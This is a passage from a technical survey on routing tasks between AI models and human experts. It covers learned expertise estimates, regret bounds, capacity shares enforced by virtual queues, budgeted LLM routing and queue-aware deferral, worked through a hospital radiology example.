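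p = σ(m · x), w = p(1 − p),

V_new = V − w(Vx)(Vx)ᵀ / (1 + w xᵀVx),

m_new = m + V_new x (r − p).

p is the model's prediction before the result arrives, so r − p measures how surprising the result was. The most uncertain weights change the most. V shrinks more when w is larger, and w peaks at p = 0.5, so the router gains the most certainty from results it could not predict.

For example, let the context be (1, 0) for a routine case and (1, 1) for a rare one. The router starts with m = (0, 0) and V equal to the identity matrix, so the radiologist's estimated accuracy is 0.50 on both kinds of case. If the radiologist then gets a rare case right, the formulas give m = (1/3, 1/3), and the estimate rises to 0.66 on rare cases and 0.58 on routine ones. With separate tallies, the routine estimate would have stayed at 0.50.

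In Thompson sampling, the router draws a set of weights from the Gaussian and uses the accuracy they imply. Wu and colleagues halve the spread of these draws, so their version explores less than the standard one.

The logistic model assumes that the log-odds of a right answer change linearly with each feature. If an AI does well on middle-aged patients but badly on children and the very old, a logistic model with age as its only feature can't represent that pattern, no matter how many results it is fitted to. A developer could add age squared as a second feature, but would have to suspect the pattern first.

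Wu and colleagues' other model finds such patterns itself. It fits 20 small decision trees to each agent's results, and each tree splits the tasks into at most eight groups using up to three yes-or-no questions about the context, such as whether the patient is over 70. Each tree uses its own bootstrap sample, a random selection of the agent's past results with some repeated and others left out. The average of the 20 predictions is the estimated accuracy. For Thompson sampling, the router instead uses the prediction of one tree picked at random. Each group must contain at least ten results, and the router refits the trees after every 20 results.

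Trees assume that accuracy is roughly constant within a few blocks of the task space, but unlike tallies they learn where the blocks are. They are weaker at measuring uncertainty. An AI with an accuracy of 0.95 has a probability of about 0.36 of getting its first 20 cases right. If it does, every bootstrap sample contains only right answers, so all 20 trees predict an accuracy of exactly 1, with no uncertainty. A tally with a flat prior would still give a range of 0.84 to 0.999. This false certainty matters less in Wu and colleagues' system, because its capacity rule guarantees every agent some work.

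### Should overall accuracy count?

Once it has estimates, the router needs a rule for using them. Bhatt and colleagues score each agent by multiplying its accuracy in the current task's region by its accuracy over all tasks:

score_a = μ_a(current region) × Σ_m P(region m) μ_a(region m).

They describe the second factor as a lookahead to the agent's future correctness. In the running example, the AI scores 0.95 × 0.845 = 0.803 on a routine case and the radiologist scores 0.90 × 0.885 = 0.797, so the case correctly goes to the AI.

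This result is sensitive to the AI's accuracy on routine cases. If that accuracy were 0.92, the AI's overall accuracy would be 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.824, and its score on a routine case would be 0.92 × 0.824 = 0.758. The radiologist's score is 0.797, so the radiologist would get the case even though the AI is more accurate on it. The radiologist would get the rare cases too, so overall accuracy would be 0.885, compared with 0.899 under perfect routing. When cases are assigned by this product, the AI needs an accuracy of about 0.946 on routine cases to get any of them, although anything above 0.90 should be enough.

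The router withholds routine cases from the AI because the AI is bad at rare ones, which the router would not have given it anyway. Sending one scan to an agent doesn't commit the hospital to using that agent for the next, so the agent's accuracy on other kinds of case is irrelevant. Even if the choice were permanent, the router should score each agent by the sum of its expected rewards on the present and future tasks, not by the product, which is the chance that the agent would get both this task and one random future task right.

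The second factor, the agent's overall record, can help when the agent has few results in a region. An agent with three results in a region and 500 elsewhere probably performs there much as it does overall, and a good estimate would take that into account. But the overall record should influence the estimate less as results in the region accumulate. This happens when the router has a suitable prior, but in the product the overall record has the same influence however many results there are.

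Bhatt and colleagues also divide the score by the agent's cost, which can further distort the choice. If the AI cost a tenth as much as the radiologist, it would be chosen for the rare cases too, because its score would be 0.507/0.1 = 5.07 against the radiologist's 0.752. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad a wrong diagnosis is compared with the price of a reading, which the ratio leaves out. To use the deferral loss, which adds a fee to the loss from errors, the hospital has to state that trade-off. The rule is also greedy, so an unlucky start can shut out a good agent, as explained earlier.

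### Learning with a changing pool of agents

Dang and colleagues provide an algorithm that learns online as agents come and go, along with a bound on its regret. Their router can answer a task itself, by choosing one of the possible labels, or defer to an agent. Each round has five steps:

1. A task arrives, and the router sees its context and which agents are available.
2. The router computes a score for every label and every available agent. Each score is a linear function of the context.
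3. With probability 1 − γ_t the router takes the option with the highest score. With probability γ_t it picks an available option uniformly at random.
4. The router learns whether the chosen answer was right and, if it deferred, what the agent cost. If its own answer was wrong, it usually doesn't learn the correct one.
5. The router adjusts its weights to reduce an estimate of the surrogate loss.

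In the theory, the probability γ_t of choosing at random on task t is t^(−1/3), capped at one half. It is 10% at the thousandth task and 1% at the millionth. About 150 of the first thousand choices are random, and about 15,000 of the first million.

These random choices would be unacceptable in medicine because they include labels as well as agents. With two possible diagnoses and two agents, half of the random choices would be diagnoses not based on the scan. A hospital could avoid this by treating its AI as one more agent, as in two-stage deferral, so that every exploratory answer at least comes from an agent that has examined the case.

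Step 5 is difficult because the surrogate loss depends on how every option would have done, and the router gets a result from only one. Dang and colleagues correct for this by importance weighting, the same kind of reweighting that Gao and colleagues apply to old records. With four options available and γ_t = 0.1, the router picks each option that doesn't have the top score with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025. If that option's answer is right, it counts 1/0.025 = 40 times. A wrong answer normally changes nothing because the estimated loss is then zero, so an agent that is often wrong falls behind only because it gets credit less often than the others.

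Such large weights make the estimates very noisy, and the noise determines how fast the router can learn. If the exploration rate is a constant γ, the variance of the updates grows like 1/γ, and the resulting regret grows like √(T/γ). Random choices add regret of up to γT. The two are equal when γ = T^(−1/3), and both are then T^(2/3). More exactly, the bound on expected regret is of the order of

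(B N^(3/2) ρ + 1) T^(2/3),

where B limits the size of the weights, ρ limits the size of the context, and N is the number of labels plus agents. Doubling N multiplies the main term by about 2.8.

No algorithm can beat the √T rate in general. Older methods such as EXP4 achieve that rate by tracking every candidate rule separately, which takes too much computation when there are many candidates. Ignoring constants, the √T rate means losing 1,000 rewards over a million tasks rather than 10,000.

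The T^(2/3) bound assumes that one fixed linear rule minimises the surrogate loss on every round. For the surrogate that Dang and colleagues use, the ideal scores are K − 1 for the best of K available options and −1 for the others, so they jump wherever the best option changes. Linear scores can match these jumps when routine and rare cases have separate codes, but not when the best agent changes at some point along a continuous feature, such as age. The bound then has an extra term that can grow in proportion to T.

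Dang and colleagues also prove a √T rate under a "concentrated-score" condition, but that condition excludes every case in which deferral is useful. Each label's score is its probability of being right, and each agent's score is one minus its expected cost. The condition requires the best option to have at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score on every round. The theorem covers runs of at least 16 tasks, so the best option needs at least three quarters of the total. No agent can have more than half, because the label scores add up to 1 and an agent's score is at most 1. The condition can therefore hold only if the router does best by answering every task itself. In a long run, it also requires every available agent to be almost always wrong or prohibitively expensive. Dang and colleagues call this a theoretical low-noise regime and don't claim that it holds in their experiments.

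The benchmark is also weaker than the allowance for drift suggests, because regret compares the router with the best single rule for the whole run, even if an agent's accuracy changes over time. Suppose the AI is better in the first half of the year and the radiologist is better by the same amount in the second. Without time as a feature, no fixed rule does better than using one of them throughout, so a router could have zero regret while giving half its cases to the less accurate agent. With time as a feature, a linear rule can switch between two agents only once for any given kind of case.

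In their main experiment, Dang and colleagues routed 100,000 news articles in four categories. At first, each of three simulated agents was always right on two categories and guessed on the other two. Their specialities and availability then shifted gradually. The router's accuracy rose over the run, and the agents were usually right on the articles it gave them. The router's step-size rule and exploration schedule differed from those in the theory, and about 6% of its choices were random.

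An experiment with human labels on corrupted photographs compared the learned router with a simple rule. The rule used an image classifier when its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise picked a person at random. Each "person" was a pool of human labels with added noise, which left it reliable on only four of ten categories.

| | Learned router | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.2% | 61.5% |
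| Average loss, including fees | 0.395 | 0.413 |
| Images sent to people | 95% | 55% |

The router learned who was good at what. The three pools were right on about 44% of images overall, but on 58% to 80% of the images the router chose for them. However, the router used far more human time to gain 3.7 points of accuracy. A rule that picks people at random is also easy to beat when their specialities differ so much. Neither availability nor expertise changed in this experiment, so it didn't test whether the router adapts.

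### Forgetting old results

Forgetting old results helps a router when accuracy changes for reasons that the context doesn't include. Developers can handle some other changes by adding information to the context. For example, if radiologists make more errors late in a shift, the developer can add the hour, and old results from late shifts remain useful. The same applies to a new scanner once the router has some results from it.

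A router that weights all results equally adapts slowly. Suppose the AI has been right on 950 of 1,000 routine scans when its accuracy drops to 0.80. Its average takes another 500 scans to fall to the radiologist's accuracy of 0.90, and by then it has made about 50 more errors than the radiologist would have. With discounting, the router adapts faster because it multiplies the old tallies by a factor d just below 1 before adding each new result. If d = 0.99, the estimate falls below 0.90 after about 41 scans, when the AI has made about four extra errors.

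Discounting old results makes the router's estimates noisier, because a discount factor of 0.99 leaves it with the equivalent of a few hundred results at most. With a factor of 0.90, the standard error of the AI's estimated accuracy on routine scans is 0.05, as large as the gap that the router has to detect. Discounted bandit methods also reduce the weight of past results for agents that aren't getting work. The estimates for those agents become more uncertain over time, so an upper-confidence-bound rule eventually tries them again.

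The alternative is to keep all past results until a test detects a change, then discard them and start again. A CUSUM test adds up how far results fall below the agent's usual accuracy, less a small allowance, and resets to zero whenever the total goes negative. With a usual accuracy of 0.95 and an allowance of 0.05, each error adds 0.90 and each right answer subtracts 0.10. At an accuracy of 0.80, the total rises by an average of 0.10 per scan, so an alarm set at 5 would go off after roughly 50 scans. A generalised likelihood ratio (GLR) test checks whether two different accuracies, before and after some date, fit the record much better than one. Both tests need results, so they can't detect that an idle agent has improved unless the router occasionally gives it a task. Slow outcomes delay every method. If biopsy results take three weeks, the first evidence of a change arrives three weeks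 late.

In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil and colleagues tested all these options on one synthetic task and three weather forecasting tasks, with agents that left and returned. The figures are average costs, which combine squared forecasting error and fees, so lower is better.

| How the router treats old results | Synthetic | Melbourne | Jena | Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 0.085 | 4.61 | 4.03 | 2.66 |
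| Discounts | 0.088 | 5.12 | 4.08 | 2.64 |
| Restarts after a CUSUM alarm | 0.105 | 5.62 | 4.33 | 2.79 |
| Restarts after a GLR alarm | 0.103 | 5.25 | 4.35 | 2.91 |

Restarting was worse than keeping all records on all four tasks, and discounting was worse on three. Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, using data from the same three places. Restarting was always worse than keeping all records, and discounting was better only in Melbourne, by 0.5%. Most of the agents on the real data were forecasting models that did not change during the test, so restarting probably discarded records that were still useful. A hospital whose AI vendor releases a new version every few months might get a different result.

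For conditions that alternate, the same study suggests a better option, a model with several regimes, such as ordinary demand and a demand shift. Each regime has its own pattern of changes in the agents' forecasts. The router updates the probability of each regime as outcomes arrive, so it can reuse what it learned earlier when an old regime returns. In a simulation with regime changes, adding the switching model cut costs by 43% when the model had the true parameters. When conditions were stable, its cost was only slightly higher than that of a model with one regime, at 0.116 against 0.114.

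### Agents who leave, return or join

The simplest way to handle an absent agent is to exclude it from the choice, which Bhatt and colleagues do with a yes-or-no flag for each agent on each task. They use the same flag to enforce legal limits, such as allowing only human agents on high-risk decisions. Dang and colleagues also keep an absent agent's weights fixed while it is away, so when a radiologist returns from two weeks' leave, the router resumes with the estimate it had before.

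An old estimate may be out of date, though, and results from other agents can help to correct it. In the switching model, Montreuil and colleagues treat agents' forecasts as partly driven by shared causes. Suppose agent k is available and agent l is away. If k's forecast d_k differs from its expected value m_k, the router updates its expectation for l by

m_l(new) = m_l + (c_lk / v_k)(d_k − m_k),

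where v_k is the variance of k's forecast and c_lk is the covariance between the two agents' forecasts. The variance of l's forecast falls by a fraction equal to the squared correlation. If both variances are 4 and the correlation is 0.8, a forecast from k that is 2 degrees higher than expected raises the expectation for l by 1.6 degrees and cuts the variance from 4 to 1.44. The router hasn't consulted l at all.

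To learn those correlations, the router needs an archive, collected before deployment, in which every available agent forecast the same events. Remembering absent agents also helped only slightly. When Montreuil and colleagues withdrew three agents for successive periods of the Jena test, the average cost was 2.906 if the router kept their records and 2.915 if it reset them. Most of the benefit came just after an agent returned.

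A new agent has no record, but it may resemble its colleagues. Suppose the hospital's previous radiologists averaged 0.85 on rare cases. The router could start a new one at Beta(8.5, 1.5), which has a mean of 0.85 and the weight of ten cases. If the newcomer gets the first rare case wrong, the estimate falls to 0.77, still above the AI's 0.60. With a flat prior it would fall to 0.33, and a greedy router might never give the newcomer another rare case. The risk is that the router takes longer to find out if the newcomer is worse than their predecessors. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil et al.) limits a similar risk when learning how to correct agents' forecasts. Its method gives equal initial weight to a model fitted to all agents and one fitted only to the newcomer, then shifts weight towards whichever has the smaller errors on the newcomer's forecasts.

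## The case for pricing each agent's limited capacity

A router that has measured every agent's expertise exactly can still assign tasks badly if it ignores how much work each agent can take. Suppose the hospital's radiologist has time for only 20% of cases, so the AI must handle the other 80%. Rare cases make up 30% of the total, so the AI must take at least a third of them, even though it is much worse at them. For each routine case the radiologist reads, the AI must take one more rare case.

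Wu and colleagues describe these limits as long-run shares. Each agent a has a capacity share, α_a, the fraction of tasks it should handle over time, and the shares add up to 1. A router that ignores the context can meet these shares only by assigning cases at random in those proportions. In the hospital, that gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.845 + 0.2 × 0.885 = 0.853.

### The shadow-price rule

Wu and colleagues prove that the best policy that meets the shares has a simple form. Each agent has a constant λ_a, and the policy gives each task to the agent with the highest adjusted expertise:

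φ*(x) = argmax_a [ μ_a(x) − λ_a ].

The constant λ_a is a shadow price, meaning the reward that one more unit of the agent's capacity would add.

To derive the rule, let P(a|x) be the probability that a policy gives context x to agent a. The aim is to maximise the expected value of Σ_a P(a|x) μ_a(x), subject to E[P(a|x)] = α_a for every agent. Attaching a price to each of these constraints gives the Lagrangian

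L = E[ Σ_a P(a|x) (μ_a(x) − λ_a) ] + Σ_a λ_a α_a.

The last sum is the same for every policy, and the choice for one context doesn't affect the choice for any other. For given prices, L is therefore highest when each context goes to the agent with the highest μ_a(x) − λ_a. If this policy also meets the shares, no other policy that meets them has a higher reward before prices, because the same total price, Σ_a λ_a α_a, is subtracted from the reward of every such policy.

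With two agents, only the difference between the prices matters. Agent 1 gets the task when the contextual reward gap Δ(x) is above λ₁ − λ₂. In effect, the router ranks the contexts by the gap and gives agent 1 the top fraction α₁.

In the hospital, the right price for the radiologist is 0.25 if the AI's price is zero. The radiologist's adjusted score is then 0.65 on routine cases, where the AI scores 0.95, so the router sends all of those to the AI. On rare cases both score 0.60. The router breaks the tie by sending two thirds of the rare cases to the radiologist, which exactly fills the radiologist's 20% share. With a continuous context, ties like this don't arise. Accuracy is 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.895, which is 42 more correct answers per thousand cases than random assignment gives.

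The price also measures the value of more of the radiologist's time. One more reading would go to a rare case that the AI now handles and would add 0.25 expected right answers, so it is worth paying for if a right diagnosis is worth more than four times the cost of a reading. The price falls once the radiologist has time for all the rare cases. If the radiologist had to read 40% of cases, some would be routine, and each extra routine case would lower the expected number of right answers by 0.05. If 40% were only a maximum, the radiologist could stop at 30% and the price would be zero.

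At a price of 0.25, some cases that the radiologist reads better than the AI should still go to the AI. If the hospital had a third kind of case on which the radiologist was 0.10 more accurate, the AI should read those cases, because the radiologist's time does more good on the rare cases.

Prices also make routing useful when one agent is better at everything. Suppose a senior radiologist is right on 97% of routine cases and 92% of rare ones, while a junior colleague is right on 94% and 80%. If the senior had unlimited time, the hospital would not need a router. But if 30% of cases are rare and the senior can read only 30% of all cases, assigning cases at random gives 91.5% accuracy, while sending the senior all the rare ones gives 93.4%.

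### Learning the prices with a virtual queue

The right prices depend on every agent's expertise and on the mix of future cases, and the router has neither when it starts. Wu and colleagues therefore adjust the prices as they go, with a method from the control of communication networks. Each agent has a virtual queue, Q_a, which starts at zero and changes after every task:

Q_a(new) = max(0, Q_a + I_a − α_a),

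where I_a is 1 if the agent got the task and 0 if it didn't. No task waits in this queue. It is a running count of how far the agent's assignments exceed its share. The router gives the next task to the agent with the highest value of

μ_a(x) − η Q_a,

using its current estimate of μ_a(x), which comes from the logistic or tree model described earlier. The penalty η is a constant that the developer chooses, and ηQ_a takes the place of the shadow price.

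The table shows this rule applied to six cases with η = 0.5, the value in most of Wu and colleagues' experiments. It uses the agents' true accuracies to separate the effect of the queue from errors in learning.

| Case | Radiologist's queue | AI's queue | Radiologist's score | AI's score | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, rare | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 | Radiologist |
| 2, rare | 0.8 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.60 | AI |
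| 3, routine | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | AI |
| 4, routine | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | AI |
| 5, routine | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Radiologist |
| 6, rare | 1.0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | AI |

The first rare case goes to the radiologist, whose queue rises to 0 + 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. That makes the radiologist's price 0.4, more than the 0.25 advantage on rare cases, so the second rare case goes to the AI. By the fifth case the AI has handled three in a row, and its price is high enough that the radiologist gets a routine case. This raises the radiologist's price again, just before another rare case arrives.

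The price moves in steps that are too large. The router sorts the two kinds of case correctly only while the radiologist's price is between 0.05 below the AI's and 0.25 above it. With η = 0.5, one case for the radiologist can raise the difference by 0.8, and one case for the AI can lower it by 0.2. If cases keep arriving at random, in the long run only 51% of the cases the radiologist reads are rare.

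| Rule, with the radiologist at 20% | Long-run accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.853 |
| Virtual queues, η = 0.5 | 0.866 |
| Virtual queue for the radiologist only, η = 0.5 | 0.886 |
| Virtual queues, η = 0.05 | 0.894 |
| Optimal rule | 0.895 |

A smaller penalty gives smaller steps, but it lets workloads move further from the agents' shares. Wu and colleagues prove that an agent never gets more than A(1 + 1/η) + 2 tasks above its share, where A is the number of agents. With two agents, the limit is 8 tasks when η = 0.5 and 44 when η = 0.05. A radiologist who can catch up next week might accept 44 extra cases, but one already working late might not.

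The third row of the table shows the effect of removing the AI's quota. Wu and colleagues also consider agents with no capacity limit, and they give these agents no queue. If only the radiologist has a queue, the 20% becomes a maximum, and the router never has to send the radiologist a routine case to fill a quota. The radiologist then reads only 16% of cases, all of them rare. This is probably the better design for a hospital whose AI can read any number of scans.

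### What the guarantee covers

Wu and colleagues prove that regret against the optimal rule is at most

R(T) ≤ ηT + (the learner's own regret),

where the second term is the loss from choosing agents on imperfect estimates of their expertise. The first term comes from the queues. The proof follows half the sum of the squared queue lengths. Giving a task to agent a raises this total by at most 1 + Q_a − Σ_b α_b Q_b. The optimal policy gives each agent its share, so the agents it chooses have an average queue of exactly Σ_b α_b Q_b. If the router accepts a lower reward than the optimal policy would get, the agent it picks must have a queue that is shorter by at least the lost reward divided by η. Shorter queues bring the total down, but the total can't go below zero, so these savings can't average more than 1 per task. The lost reward therefore can't average more than η per task.

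At η = 0.5, the bound allows the router to lose up to half a right answer per case. In the hospital, a router that got every assignment wrong would lose only 0.085 right answers per case compared with the optimal rule, so the bound is too loose to be useful. It becomes useful when the developer shrinks η as the run gets longer, for example to √(A/T). With two agents and 10,000 cases, η is then 0.014, and the queues account for at most 141 lost answers.

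The learner's own regret grows roughly as √T under exact Thompson sampling. Wu and colleagues have no such bound for the rules they tested, which were greedy rules and approximate versions of Thompson sampling. The limit on departures from the shares applies to all of these rules, as long as every agent has a queue.

### Tests on eight datasets

Wu and colleagues tested the queue rule on eight datasets, mostly with two agents. They ran each router on 100 random orderings of the tasks, varied the first agent's share from 20% to 80%, and compared the results with random assignment at the same shares. Each range in the table covers four routers (logistic or tree-based, greedy or Thompson sampling) and five divisions of the work.

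| Dataset | The two agents | Accuracy of each alone | Reduction in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (will a customer open a deposit?) | Models given different features | 0.91, 0.53 | 4.8–10.7 |
| Credit (will a borrower default?) | Models given different features | 0.82, 0.67 | 1.3–4.4 |
| Coupon (will a driver accept an offer?) | Models given different features | 0.72, 0.57 | 0.6–1.8 |
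| Cardio (does a patient have heart disease?) | Models given different features | 0.74, 0.58 | 1.3–4.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | Two language models | 0.32, 0.47 | 2.5–6.2 |
| Civil (is a comment toxic?) | Two language models | 0.58, 0.56 | 4.1–6.7 |
| Camelyon17 (does an image show a tumour?) | Classifiers trained at different hospitals | 0.69, 0.69 | 4.3–8.0 |
| ImageNet16H (noisy photographs) | A person and an image classifier | 0.77, 0.86 | 1.3–4.2 |

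Every router beat random assignment on every dataset. The tree-based routers usually outperformed the logistic ones, and greedy choice did about as well as Thompson sampling, probably because the shares guarantee every agent some work. The identical figures for Credit and Cardio look like a copying error. In further runs with equal shares and the features divided differently, the greedy tree-based router cut errors by 0.6 to 3.4 points on Credit and by 2.5 to 6.4 on Cardio.

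Beating random assignment is weak evidence for routing when one agent is much stronger. On Bank, splitting the work evenly at random gives an error rate of about 28%. Even the largest reduction, 10.7 points, would leave it at about 17%, while the stronger model alone gets only 9% wrong. Since both agents are software, only the experimenters' quota prevents the stronger one from doing all the work. Camelyon17 is better evidence because each classifier alone is wrong on 31% of the images, and with equal shares the routers reduced the error to about 23%.

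The agents also limit how far the results apply to hospitals. In the four tabular datasets, one agent was a logistic regression that used at most a fifth of the features and the other was a larger model that used the rest, so the agents differed in expertise by design. When Wu and colleagues varied this split on Bank, the average gain ranged from 0.9 to 4.3 points. The language models are several generations old, and the MMLU test has only 217 questions from two subjects. The only human agent is one annotator, whose answers on 200 images are each repeated ten times to make 2,000 tasks. In every test the router also got immediate feedback on whether the answer was right, whereas a hospital may wait weeks for a biopsy result.

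The queues kept the agents close to their target shares. With a target of 20%, the final share was within about 0.1 percentage points on seven datasets and about 1.1 points on MMLU, where the run was short. In a simulation with a known optimal price difference of 0.481, the difference implied by the queues averaged 0.471 over the last 500 of 5,000 tasks. But with the shares in that simulation and η = 0.5, a single assignment could raise the difference by 0.7 or lower it by 0.3. When Wu and colleagues varied η on Camelyon17, smaller values gave fewer errors, and at η = 5 the router did little better than random assignment.

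Assigning tasks in batches avoids much of this problem. If the hospital collects 100 scans before assigning any, the router can rank them by the gap and give the radiologist the top 20. About 99% of such batches contain at least 20 rare cases, so the radiologist would almost never read a routine one. On Bank, Wu and colleagues found that batches of 100 gave a modest but consistent improvement over assigning tasks one at a time. Very large batches did worse because the router had to assign too many tasks before it received any results. A hospital could batch its screening scans, but not emergency scans.

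### Shares and budgets

A capacity share limits how many tasks one agent handles. A budget limits total spending and leaves the router free to spend the money on any mix of agents. Under a budget, the optimal rule has a single price, λ, which it multiplies by each agent's cost. The router chooses the agent with the highest value of

μ_a(x) − λ c_a(x).

Suppose a hospital has two radiologists who charge the same fee, and one is better at everything. With only a budget, the router sends the better one every case that goes to a person, even if that is more than anyone could read. Preventing this requires a separate limit and price for each radiologist. However, a budget can account for cases that take different amounts of work. If a scan takes twice as long to read, and so costs twice as much, the radiologist needs twice the advantage to justify reading it, whereas a limit on the radiologist's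 share of cases counts that scan the same as any other.

*Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) studies routing with a limited budget for human answers. For each of T tasks, the router can use a model's answer for free or pay for a human's, until it has spent B in total. The algorithm uses separate regression models to estimate the model's reward, the human's reward and the human's cost. It uses optimistic estimates, high for the rewards and low for the cost. It also puts a price on the budget, which it raises after a task that costs more than B/T, the average the budget allows, and lowers after one that costs less.

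With d features and T tasks, the regret of this algorithm grows roughly as d√T if the budget B is a fixed fraction of T. The proof requires a large budget, with B greater than √d × T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, 50,000 tasks with 20 features would need a budget of about 15,000, enough to send 30% of tasks to people at the maximum cost of 1 each. In simulations with a budget of 8,000, regret still grew more slowly than the number of tasks, so the requirement may be stricter than necessary.

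Reid and colleagues use "full information" to mean that the router always sees how the model did but sees how the human did only after deferring to the human. Wu and colleagues later misdescribed the study as assuming that the router sees both outcomes, whichever one it chooses. Reid and colleagues also analyse ordinary bandit feedback. Their main experiments use full information, and a comparison in the appendix found little difference between the two kinds of feedback. Neither kind requires the hospital to pay a radiologist to read every scan.

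Reid and colleagues' first test on human data used 396 people who had each solved ten online puzzles, which involved packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. The model was a simple program, chosen because it did about as well as people on average but was good at different puzzles. Without a budget limit, the router clearly outperformed both the people and the program. It fell substantially further short of the best possible choices when the budget was a half or a quarter of the cost of consulting a person every time, partly because it had fewer human answers to learn from.

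The second test used ImageNet16H with answers from 145 people, and the cost was the time a person took. The router did worst with the smallest budget and the weaker of two image classifiers. Many people took far longer than the median time, and the router could not predict these costs well. Pricing works less well when the router's cost predictions are less accurate.

### Budgets for language models

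Language models are the main use for budgeted routing today, because each call has a price and the prices differ enormously. Panda, Magazine and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive LLM Routing under Budget Constraints*, treat the problem as an online knapsack, in which a buyer with a fixed budget must accept or reject offers as they arrive. A model is eligible for a query only if its expected reward per dollar is at least

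(L/e) × (Ue/L)^z,

where z is the fraction of the budget already spent, e is 2.718, and L and U are the lowest and highest rewards per dollar that the developer expects. If L is 1 and U is 1,000, the threshold starts at 0.37, reaches 19 when half the money is gone, and ends at 1,000. The router then picks the eligible model with the highest expected reward.

Unlike a shadow price, this rule doesn't account for how much reward the extra money buys. Suppose half the budget is left, one model has an expected reward of 0.90 for $0.001, and another has 0.91 for $0.03. Both are eligible, so the router pays 30 times as much for a gain of 0.01. Even so, the rule did well against a fixed price that Panda and colleagues tuned with hindsight. It scored 0.656 against 0.608 at the smallest budget and was behind at only one of four budgets, by 0.0025.

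Their router reached 93% of GPT-4's performance at 25% of its cost on RouterBench, a public collection of answers from 11 models, all now obsolete. The budget applied only after a learning phase that had ten times as many queries as the phase that followed. The 25% therefore leaves out most of what a company would have spent.

A company that doesn't know how many queries it will get can't divide a fixed sum among them. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, sets a ceiling B on the average cost per request instead, and adjusts the price after each one:

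λ(new) = λ + 0.05 × (c̄/B − 1), kept between 0 and 5,

where c̄ is a moving average of recent costs. This is nearly the same formula as the virtual queue's, with spending relative to the ceiling in place of assignments relative to the share. Spending can stay well below the ceiling if cheap models are good enough.

Taberner-Miller tested the router on 1,824 benchmark prompts with three models that differed in cost by a factor of about 530. The router reached 92% of the quality of the most expensive model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 2% of the cost, or $0.00023 per request. Matching prompts to models contributed very little to this result. The router sent 56% of prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 0.793 on its own, and 44% to Mistral Large, which scores 0.923. A random mix in those proportions would score 0.850, or 91% of Gemini's 0.932.

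The adjustable price was more useful for controlling spending. In one test, Gemini was almost free for a while, then returned to its normal price. Taberner-Miller's router used Gemini more while it was cheap, and after Gemini's price went back up, the router's average cost was at most 4% above the ceiling. The same learning method without the adjustable price overspent by a factor of up to 5.5. These tests replayed stored answers that another language model had scored. Also, a ceiling on average cost doesn't limit the total bill if traffic suddenly increases.

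Other systems set the trade-off differently. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), each user chooses the weights on quality and cost. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 amount to a fixed price of 0.25 per unit of cost, with no set limit on total spending. *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026) instead minimises cost while keeping quality above a required level with high probability.

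All of this is harder when the budget is a hard limit and the cost of a call is uncertain. A language model's charge depends on the length of its answer, which nobody can predict accurately. Panda and colleagues use each model's average length, but one unusually long answer can use up the remaining budget and leave nothing for later tasks. *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the price to a cautious estimate of the cost. Its router divides the possible lengths into intervals and learns the probability that an answer will exceed each boundary. It then uses these probabilities to calculate a cost that the call is unlikely to exceed. Using more intervals makes this figure more precise but requires more data.

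With the smallest budgets, Qin and colleagues' router solved an average of 216 competition mathematics problems from MATH500 and 85 science questions from GPQA. Both figures are more than twice those of the next best method. On coding problems, it solved 682 for $0.81, while a commercial router solved 623 for $22.86. The $0.81 covers only the test phase, while the $22.86 covers the commercial router's whole run.

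Qin and colleagues also show that the value of caution depends on how many tasks remain. They compare a model with predictable costs to one that is usually cheaper but occasionally very expensive. If few tasks remain, the router should choose the risky model, because running out of money would affect few other tasks. If more remain, it should choose the predictable model to protect them. But if the same budget has to cover a very large number of tasks, the risky model is again the best first choice, because the predictable model's higher usual cost would leave too many tasks unserved.

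## The case for deciding by the length of the human review queue

Capacity shares and budgets limit how much work a radiologist gets over a week or a month, but they don't account for whether the radiologist is busy now. Even the virtual queue counts only past assignments. Referring a scan to an idle radiologist takes only the time needed to read it. If five scans are already waiting, the referral also means a late diagnosis for the patient and may delay any scan referred afterwards. This added delay is called congestion. A router with a fixed accuracy threshold or a fixed share doesn't adjust for congestion, so it refers too few cases when the radiologist is free and too many when the radiologist is busy.

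### The cost of one more referral

Saketos and colleagues derive an exact rule for this problem. In their model, a language model answers each query and attaches one of K confidence levels. For example, the language model can generate 20 answers, keep the most common one and count how many agree with it, which gives 21 levels, from no usable answer to full agreement. The router sees the level but not the query or the answer. It either accepts the answer or puts the query in a queue for human reviewers. An answer at level j is right with probability h_j, which doesn't have to rise with j.

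There are three costs. Accepting a wrong answer costs c_e, each review costs c_exp, and each waiting query costs c_hold per round, where a round is the time between one possible arrival and the next. The expected error cost of accepting an answer at level j is therefore c_e(1 − h_j). If b queries are already waiting at round t, the marginal cost of deferring another is

M_t(b) = c_exp + E[U_{t+1}(b⁺)] − E[U_{t+1}(b⁻)],

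where b⁺ and b⁻ are the queue lengths at the next round with and without the extra query, and U_{t+1} is the expected cost of everything from then on under the best policy. The router should defer when the expected error cost exceeds the marginal cost, which means when

h_j < 1 − M_t(b)/c_e.

The router calculates U backwards. After the last round, the only cost left is the wait while reviewers clear the queue. The router uses this to find the best decision for every queue length in the last round, then in the round before, and so on. Saketos and colleagues prove that the marginal cost never falls as the queue grows.

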